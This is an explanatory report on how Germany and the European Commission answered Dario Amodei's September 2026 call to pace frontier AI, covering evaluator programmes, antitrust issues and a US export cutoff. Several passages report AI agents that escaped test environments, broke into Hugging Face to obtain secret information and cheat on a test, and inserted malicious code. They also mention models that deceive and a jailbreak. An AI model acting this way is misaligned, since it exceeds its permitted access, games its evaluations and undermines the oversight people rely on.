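# How Germany and the European Commission answered the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI, September 2026

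## The exchange of September 2026 and who took part

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published an essay on the pace of AI development. He asked the companies that build the most capable AI to raise its capabilities more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. Germany's digital ministry answered on Monday 14 September that stopping development was not a viable option for Europe. The same day Thomas Regnier, spokesperson for the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, responded that AI companies have to prove their services safe if they want to operate in the EU. On Wednesday 16 September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took up Amodei's phrase and called for Europe to "pace the frontier".

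The replies were brief and did not all address the same question. Amodei had asked for a slowdown, but the German ministry, according to the fullest reports of its statement, rejected a halt, which he had not proposed. Regnier spoke about the conditions for offering AI in Europe, regardless of the pace of development elsewhere. Von der Leyen came closer to Amodei's position than either of Monday's statements had.

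### What a slowdown means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" means that the same model can do many kinds of work, such as writing computer code, drafting a contract and planning an experiment, unlike software that does a single job, such as reading X-rays. A model stops being a frontier model once clearly better ones appear. Few companies have the money and computing power to build one. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are among them, and both are American.

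In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls a slowdown "pacing" and writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training and releasing models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He expects progress to still seem fast.

A halt would stop development altogether, while a temporary pause would stop it for a set period. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, asked the industry to pause for six months. Amodei says the idea made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks that now worry him.

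A government can therefore oppose a halt and still accept a slowdown. Some press reports in September conflated the two, especially when covering the German statement.

### AI agents that left their tests

Both European replies came after a summer in which AI agents got out of the systems meant to contain them. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, running programs and using other tools with little human direction. Developers try out agents in test environments, which are closed-off computer systems where a mistake should do no harm outside.

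The best-known case became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had, on its own, broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (Choe, 2026). The company said the system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had obtained secret information that would let it cheat on the test.

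Amodei describes the incident in darker terms, as a swarm of agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He considers those targets unrelated to the task, whereas OpenAI links the break-in to the test itself. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a later swarm that is much more capable and behaves no better. Choe reports that some researchers object to calling the system "rogue" because it was still working towards a goal that people had set.

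Amodei says that incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He asks every frontier company to behave as if the Hugging Face break-in had been its own.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had already responded to the July disclosure in a Reuters interview on 30 July, which the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat carried as *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026). In the article, he drew two lessons from the incident, that AI needs stronger safeguards and that Europe should hurry to build its own AI industry. His ministry made both points again six weeks later, so its September reply to Amodei drew on positions he had already taken.

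Von der Leyen also raised the incidents in her speech, referring to agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. A month later, the EU had moved towards enforcing its AI rules, as the title of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) indicates.

### From the resignations to the Strasbourg speech

The exchange began with two departures from Anthropic. In the week of 7 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, announced his resignation. He accused both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On Friday 11 September, Joe Benton, who had worked on one of Anthropic's safety teams, published his own reasons for leaving. He wanted "to hold AI companies accountable" (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow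 down for safety*, 2026) and warned that humanity might not survive the transition to advanced AI. He wrote that many safety researchers he knew meant well but felt caught in a race. If they stopped, less scrupulous people would replace them, and if they carried on, they might contribute to great harm.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, says Coxon's departure set the industry alight. He has an interest in that reading, since his organisation has campaigned for a pause for three years. Amodei's essay appeared the day after Benton's post, but he gives two other reasons for his change of mind, AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face break-in. The timing suggests that the resignations added to the pressure on him, but it does not establish that they caused the essay.

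Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same within hours, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has a large AI business, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman also told the magazine Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing the safety work still to do. Because of these statements, the German ministry could refer two days later to warnings from more than one leading developer. Some people were skeptical of the warnings. Some critics have long regarded such talk as a way of advertising how powerful the products are, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for possible stock market listings.

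Germany and the Commission responded on Monday 14 September. The ministry ruled out a halt and said that Europe needs more AI development to strengthen its digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to build, run and control the digital technology it depends on. It also said that effective regulation would have to involve the United States and China. Regnier supported innovation and demanded proof of safety.

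On Wednesday 16 September, von der Leyen gave the State of the Union address, in which the Commission's president sets out priorities for the coming year. She spoke in Strasbourg to the members of the European Parliament, with the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, in attendance, according to the European Commission's *State of the Union Address 2026 by Ursula von der Leyen* (2026). AI was one of many subjects in the speech, and the general theme was European independence. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) told the chamber that "the fate of Europe must remain in the hands of Europeans".

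Von der Leyen openly relied on the industry's own warnings about AI. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*, quote her as saying that company heads had told Europe "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", by which she meant AI that helps to improve itself. She announced a meeting with the main frontier companies about pacing. She also promised to work more closely on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) lists this pledge alongside the call for pacing in its summary of the speech.

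### Who spoke for whom

The German statement came from an unnamed spokesperson for the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation, Wildberger's department. As the ministry's official line, it carries more weight than a minister's passing remark, but it is neither a cabinet decision nor a vote of the German parliament. The spokesperson also described what would be viable "for Europe", and the Danish newspaper B.T. wrote that Germany was now objecting on Europe's behalf. Germany has no mandate to speak for the other 26 EU members.

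Regnier is a European Commission spokesperson, so he explains its existing policy to reporters and does not make new policy. Von der Leyen leads the Commission and sets its political direction, so a new emphasis in her annual address can change what its officials work on. Although she is a former German minister, she represents the EU and takes no instructions from Berlin.

None of these statements is law. Amodei can commit only his own company, and the ministry and Regnier were responding to a news event. Von der Leyen's speech contained plans. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a leaflet of quotations and initiatives from the speech, lists a meeting on pacing at which the companies would discuss how Europe can support the industry's existing efforts. It also lists continued cooperation with partners on model testing and early warning, and initiatives planned for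 November on industrial uses of AI in fields such as health and transport. It lists no bill that would limit how fast anyone may develop AI. The Commission would have to propose such a bill, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, would have to agree to it.

That procedure produced the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in 2024. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so Germany cannot replace it with a looser or stricter version. The Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models, through its AI Office. National authorities, including Germany's, oversee most other uses of AI on their own territory.

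Berlin therefore has little direct say over a company like Anthropic under the Act. It does have a large vote in the Council, public money for research and computing centres, and responsibility for its own national security. It also has a seat in the G7, a forum of seven large industrial democracies and the EU. The ministry says it needs both the United States and China, but China does not belong to the G7.

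### How the statements of 14 September reached the public

Amodei's essay and von der Leyen's address are public, so anyone can check quotations against them. The exact wording of Monday's two statements is harder to check because they reached the public mainly through news agencies, and partly in translation.

Reuters reported Regnier's remarks in a two-sentence dispatch, with only one sentence about what he said. The dispatch appears in The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* with a note that the story was still developing. It is entirely in indirect speech, so the verb "prove" may be Regnier's or the reporter's. This matters because a spokesperson might say "prove" to describe a duty that companies already have under EU law, or to make a political demand of them, and it isn't clear from a one-sentence paraphrase which he meant.

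The German statement is better documented. The fullest account of Reuters' report is a Chinese article on the news portal Ifeng (凤凰网), *德国数字部：停止AI发展对欧洲不可行 有效监管需中美参与* (2026). Its central quotation translates roughly as "We do not think stopping development is a viable option for Europe." The spokesperson added that the digital ministry took the developers' warnings seriously, and that AI systems able to break out of a test environment and enter other systems by themselves would be a "completely new threat scenario" that called for new policy.

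Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*, a Turkish agency report from Berlin, makes the same points without crediting Reuters, including the ministry's rejection of a stop. According to the Chinese version, Germany is already pressing the issue at the G7, while according to the Turkish one, it is going to raise it there.

Other reports were unclear about what the ministry had rejected. The headline of B.T.'s *Tyskland tror ikke på begrænsning af kunstig intelligens* (2026), which the Danish news agency Ritzau based on Reuters, says that Germany does not believe in limiting AI, but the quotation below it is about a halt.

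The German-language coverage raises a more serious doubt. *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026), on the financial news site FinanzNachrichten.de, says in its headline that the federal government opposes "Drosselung", or throttling, which is much closer to a slowdown. Its quotation from the government begins "Das sehen wir für Europa als nicht", roughly "We see that, for Europe, as not". "That" refers to something outside the quotation, and the preceding sentence, in the reporter's own words, is about American companies wanting to throttle research and development. If a journalist had asked about throttling, the government was rejecting the slowdown itself.

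The Chinese, Danish and Turkish versions all support "halt" instead, though at least two of them draw on the same Reuters report and so are not independent evidence. "Halt" is the better-supported reading. Amodei had asked for a slowdown short of a halt, and on that reading Germany did not give its view of one.

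## Amodei's case for slowing frontier AI

In January 2026, Amodei rejected the course he would recommend in September. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies held back. By the end of July, support for a slowdown had grown within the industry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Their employers might all prefer a slower race, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Amodei's plan reflects that problem, since a company can take only the first step without the others.

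### From faster progress to an extra year or two

Amodei begins by saying that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI does a growing part of the work of building its own successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage from November in which Amodei describes its degrees. He puts routine jobs at one end, such as writing code to filter training data, which models have done inside AI companies for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor, and that successor would build the next, with no person intervening or understanding the process. He says AI cannot do that yet but may be able to soon. He fears that self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces.

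It is hard to establish from outside how far this has already gone. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports that much of the confidential evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

His second reason is the Hugging Face break-in. He fears a later swarm that is more capable and just as misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. He worries that within six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

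Counted from the essay's publication, that window runs from March to September 2027. Amodei presents it as a worry based on the accelerating rate of progress, so it depends on his first premise. If self-improvement speeds up progress less than he thinks, the danger will come later. He also assumes that misalignment will stay about where it was in July while capability grows. Safety research could prove that assumption wrong, and in the rest of his argument he asks for time to do that research.

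Amodei thinks researchers could use a slowdown well now, though they could not have in 2023. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which he says makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. He believes that spending "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A slowdown would also give the public more time to decide how it wants the technology used.

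Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, not one or two, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align AI far more capable than people. This is consistent with Amodei's September essay, which said only that the extra time would greatly reduce the risk. But it contradicts *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written in November, which claims that with the right choices "we can make [the risks of AI] very small".

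*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If only companies in democracies slowed down, a delay of one or two years could use up that lead, but Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice it. Lifland concludes that a long enough slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He seems right on these figures, which makes the last and hardest part of Amodei's plan more important than its place in the list suggests.

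### What he had asked for in June

Three months before the September essay, Amodei wanted governments to move faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* whom two hobbits try to rouse while an army cuts down his forest. His main proposal borrowed from aviation, where a regulator certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), models above a set threshold of computing power would have to pass outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those dangers. The government could block a model based on the results, but only for these four risks and with safeguards against political favouritism.

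The essay's other topics include wage insurance for workers, faster approval of drugs that AI discovers and a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Automated research was on his list of dangers in June, but his remedy then was a standard for each model to meet, and a company that met it quickly could have moved on to the next model at full speed. In September he called for slowing development itself. He also proposed earlier checks, with evaluators examining how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. The November essay combines the two approaches in an outline for American legislation, with compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and a power to block that also covers training and use inside the company. Internal models can also do harm, as when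 agents running in a test broke into Hugging Face.

### Who would have to act

Anthropic immediately committed to the first measure, which it can take without anyone else's consent. A team of outside evaluators would get lasting access to the company, much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that produce them. According to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, this access involves desks, badges, company laptops and a right to publish findings. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, since a competitor will not hold back on trust alone.

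Amodei's model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, argues that the comparison leaves out the serious government penalties that make bank supervision work. An evaluator whom a company invites in can embarrass the company but cannot fine it. This objection holds until governments require such access by law. Amodei had partly anticipated it by calling for this requirement at every frontier company, and in November he made that one of his principles for legislation.

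Under the second measure, Anthropic and other frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

Only governments can carry out the third measure. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible", and would need a way to verify that the other side complies. By November Amodei was proposing talks with China specifically, alongside continued American export controls. He does not expect the three measures to come in strict order, and he says some may be much harder than others.

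The US Congress would have to pass the legislation Amodei outlined in November. It would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Some of these requirements overlap with the EU's AI Act. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

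### When a slowdown would begin and end

Amodei's three-step outline gives no start or end date and no level of capability that would trigger a slowdown. He thinks the time for one has already come. The closest the outline comes to an end condition applies to one model at a time. A company takes "adequate time" to align and safeguard the model, and outside evaluators confirm that it has done so. The outline doesn't specify how long is adequate or what evidence would satisfy the evaluators.

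The November proposals are more specific. Under the first, a company that had trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Under the second, once a model reached a given capability threshold, the company could not continue training or deploying it without matching improvements in safety and security.

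That second rule depends heavily on someone's judgement of when safety has caught up. Lifland thinks contested decisions like this are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving the government power to block models, because he thinks companies should not weigh the risks of their own products unsupervised. To control the pace, though, he would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A regulator can measure computing power more easily than safety, but a cap would also hold back low-risk work.

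Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, but has said that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Competitors are supposed to decide separately what to sell, what to charge and how good to make their products. If four AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly, their customers get weaker products than they would under competition, even if the motive is safety. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In June, after Anthropic had floated a coordinated and verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it. Section 1 applies to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not breach it. This helps explain why everything Anthropic has put into practice so far is unilateral.

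Concern about antitrust predates the September essay. The 2025 paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes real concern inside AI companies that working together would attract antitrust scrutiny. It also cites an earlier request from Anthropic for regulators to issue guidance on what kinds of safety coordination they would permit.

In September Amodei went further and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. As Constantin describes it, the waiver would let competitors talk about safety without the talks themselves becoming a legal problem, and governments would only have to allow the conversations, not join them. That might not be enough, because Amodei's second measure includes limits on the rate of progress, which are much closer to what antitrust law exists to stop than comparing test methods is. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the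 AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and the plan has also met suspicion in Europe that a slowdown would protect the American companies already in the lead.

Within a week, on 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance, and have no leaked documents. They also quote Altman, who said two days after the essay that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed the next day that the company had been working with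 Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating.

These are allegations, and Altman's public statements don't settle them. He agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised to give evaluators access, but he didn't commit OpenAI to a training speed. Sharing an opinion about pace doesn't clearly amount to an agreement on it. The companies' discussions during those weeks of joint work matter more to the case than the public posts. Still, the suit shows that the legal risk Amodei described is real even for companies that have announced no limit.

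An American waiver would not exempt AI companies from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition within the EU, wherever the companies have their headquarters, and its list of examples includes agreements that limit or control "technical development". The Commission enforced that part of the ban in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, a pact between AI companies would be meant to improve safety, but it would still be an agreement among competitors to hold back a technology.

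Article 101 does allow an agreement that restricts competition if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only the restrictions it needs and does not eliminate competition. The companies would have to argue that a safer model counts as progress even if it arrives later. The last condition might be the hardest to meet, because a slowdown works best when every leading developer joins, which would also leave the least competition.

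AI companies also could not ask Brussels for advance clearance, as Amodei has asked Washington. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Since then, companies have assessed their own agreements at their own risk. The Commission has written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors. It covers sustainability, and nobody had asked for one on AI safety when Amodei's essay appeared. Common testing standards would probably be easier to defend under these rules than a shared limit on the pace of AI development, but the companies would be relying on their own lawyers' reading of the treaty.

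### What became of the evaluator promise

In a post on 12 September, Altman called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and pledged, "we will do the same" (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it examines. Six METR employees received equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of sensitive findings.

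Anthropic used that authority in the first weeks. METR's November assessment of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic came with a notice that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the field to slow down. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had been made. Readers, including competitors deciding whether to slow down, therefore get an independent verdict but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

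OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as partners. Their access is more limited than the word "employee-like" suggests. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

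Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but also says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, without mentioning its earlier, stronger promise of 12 September. By December, OpenAI had kept the weaker promise and could still use the pilot as a step towards the stronger one.

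### Whether Anthropic is slowing down

Critics have faulted Anthropic for calling for a slowdown while it continues to build better models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thought Amodei was worried, but not enough to postpone the sale. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example on safety, and that this pushes everyone else to race too.

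Amodei's closest reply is that pacing never meant halting training or progress, so a new model does not by itself break his word. He also admits a tension in the November essay, writing that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission.

Alongside that essay, on 30 November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. No security incident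 prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as ready to postpone pretraining again if he is not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work, and Parekh adds that they included several of the most senior people working on capabilities.

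Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, the measure that most directly answers the charge. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security keep up with development. According to Parekh, it will last until the company improves the classifiers that detect misuse. A release pause protects the public from misuse of a new model, but it does little about self-improvement, which happens inside the company, where staff can use unreleased models.

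Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work can go ahead. Amodei wants a much longer period, 60 to 90 days, in law. Parekh notes that he describes Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. In September, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks that comparison was too generous and that he should have described the car as slowing only to 85.

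Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much the steps would slow AI development. He estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The legal version would delay the first by roughly two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. The six-week pretraining delay would have the smallest effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research would continue in the meantime. He considers that figure slightly too low.

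These are medians from very wide ranges, and another model could give quite different results. But even if Lifland is wrong by a factor of five, Anthropic's steps amount to weeks or a few months, while Amodei's case in September depended on gaining an extra year or two. Amodei himself calls the waiting period "a first small step". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

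## Germany's case against halting development in Europe

The German digital ministry answered Amodei's proposal on 14 September, when Anthropic had not yet delayed or paused any of its own work and nobody could tell how far the company would follow the proposal. The spokesperson's German wording comes from a report by the news agency dts, *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa*, published at 12:40 that day.

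### The statement in German

The spokesperson rejected a halt, saying "Das sehen wir für Europa als nicht gangbaren Weg" (roughly, "We don't see that as a workable path for Europe"). The spokesperson explained that the federal government has declared that it wants to strengthen digital sovereignty, and that this "also includes" driving AI development forward in Europe. The Danish version in B.T., taken from Reuters, says that strengthening sovereignty requires development. In the German, development is only one part of sovereignty, and the spokesperson did not name the others.

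The ministry took the developers' warnings "very seriously" ("sehr ernst"). Its sentence about models that escape their tests begins with "wenn", which can mean "if" or "when". "When" fits better because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks earlier, so the ministry was probably describing something it thought had already begun.

The dts text also suggests that the ministry's call for new policy referred to measures such as the national AI safety institute Germany is setting up. The institute has started work and is supposed to identify risks early and counter them. The German word "Sicherheit" covers both accidents and attacks, so the institute could deal with models that misbehave by themselves as well as those that criminals misuse. The spokesperson also mentioned close contact with similar institutes in partner countries and Wildberger's recent support for global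 oversight of AI.

These measures are limited to identifying dangers and discussing them with other governments. The statement gives the institute no power to hold back a model. The ministry took the companies' warnings seriously but proposed no new duties for them.

### Whether the ministry rejected a halt or a slowdown

The full German text still leaves unclear whether the ministry meant halting or throttling development. The Reuters versions include "stopping development" in the quotation, where the German text has only "that".

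The two quotations are so alike that they may be the same sentence. If so, someone at Reuters may have replaced "that" with "stopping development" so the quotation would make sense by itself. Or the spokesperson may have phrased the answer differently for each agency. Only the journalists' questions would settle which happened.

The ministry's reason was that the government wants to drive AI development forward in Europe. That goal rules out both slowing and stopping development there, whichever the spokesperson meant by the disputed word.

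Both versions of the quotation include the words "for Europe", and Amodei directed his request at the companies at the frontier, which are mostly American. Germany could consistently reject a slowdown at home and welcome one in the United States, but the ministry did not say whether it would.

Amodei's plan could still affect Europe later, because a European company that reached the frontier would presumably be subject to the common limits he proposed for companies in democracies. A government that hopes to have such a company has a reason to object early. The ministry did not make this argument, but it is a better reply to Amodei than a refusal to halt.

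### The American order of June 2026

The best evidence for the sovereignty argument had come in June. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic announced that it had disabled its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after receiving an export-control directive from the US government, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig recounts in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Export controls restrict which goods and technology may go to foreigners, and the firm describes their use on frontier models as an escalation.

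The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic shut everyone out, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying.

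The government cited national security. Rennolds writes in *'Wake-up call'* that Anthropic believed officials had learned of a possible way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get round its safeguards against helping with dangerous requests.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Users therefore went without the two models for about 19 days.

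The order came without warning for any German company that had built its work around Fable 5. The company had broken no rule, and neither Berlin nor Brussels took part in the decision or could reverse it. The sovereignty argument starts from this example. If Europe stopped developing AI, its companies and public services would depend permanently on foreign models, and a foreign government could withdraw the best of them overnight, a danger that a sceptic could have called theoretical before June.

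The episode shows that Washington can cut Europeans off and is willing to do so, but not that Europe has to build its own frontier models. A European company can also protect itself by keeping a copy of a model whose developer has published the weights. Nobody can switch off such a copy remotely, although it may be less capable than the model it replaces. Germany's argument counts against a halt in Europe, but it gives no reason for American companies not to slow down.

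The damage was also limited, because the order named two models and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. Americans had lost access as well, which probably gave the administration a domestic reason to resolve the matter quickly. A future order may not affect Americans. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and few American customers would then have reason to complain.

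Berlin did not connect its concern about sovereignty to Amodei's own proposal to let the US government block dangerous models on limited grounds. The limits would make an arbitrary order less likely, but an American agency would still decide what Europeans could use. A ministry concerned about sovereignty has more reason to worry about that power than about a slower pace of development.

### Paris, Brussels and Berlin after the cut-off

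French politicians reacted quickly and largely agreed with one another. Benjamin Haddad, the minister delegate for Europe, wrote that Europe could not settle for being an open market for technologies "designed, funded, and controlled elsewhere", and that it had to invest more and support its innovators. Rennolds quotes the former prime minister Édouard Philippe, who called AI an infrastructure as essential as electricity and said that others could unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a 2027 presidential candidate, used the same image. Jordan Bardella of the far-right National Rally wanted faster support for Mistral, the French AI model developer.

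The British and Dutch reactions were more varied. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, said Britain had left itself exposed by emphasizing safety over opportunity. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wanted Fable 5 back and also called for Dutch models.

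The Commission made a narrower objection, to treating Europeans worse than Americans. It said on 14 June that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). A government could meet that objection by shutting out everybody, as Anthropic had in practice done, and Europeans would be no better off. Haddad objected to the dependence itself, which equal treatment would leave in place.

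No German politician appears among the reactions that Rennolds collected. On 7 July, a week after access began to return, the digital ministry said it hoped that European AI models would establish themselves in the long term and reduce dependence on the United States and China, according to *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026). The ministry included China although the order had come from Washington, so it was not proposing to swap one foreign supplier for another. But "hoped" and "in the long term" are cautious words for a government that had just seen access to the best models cut off overnight.

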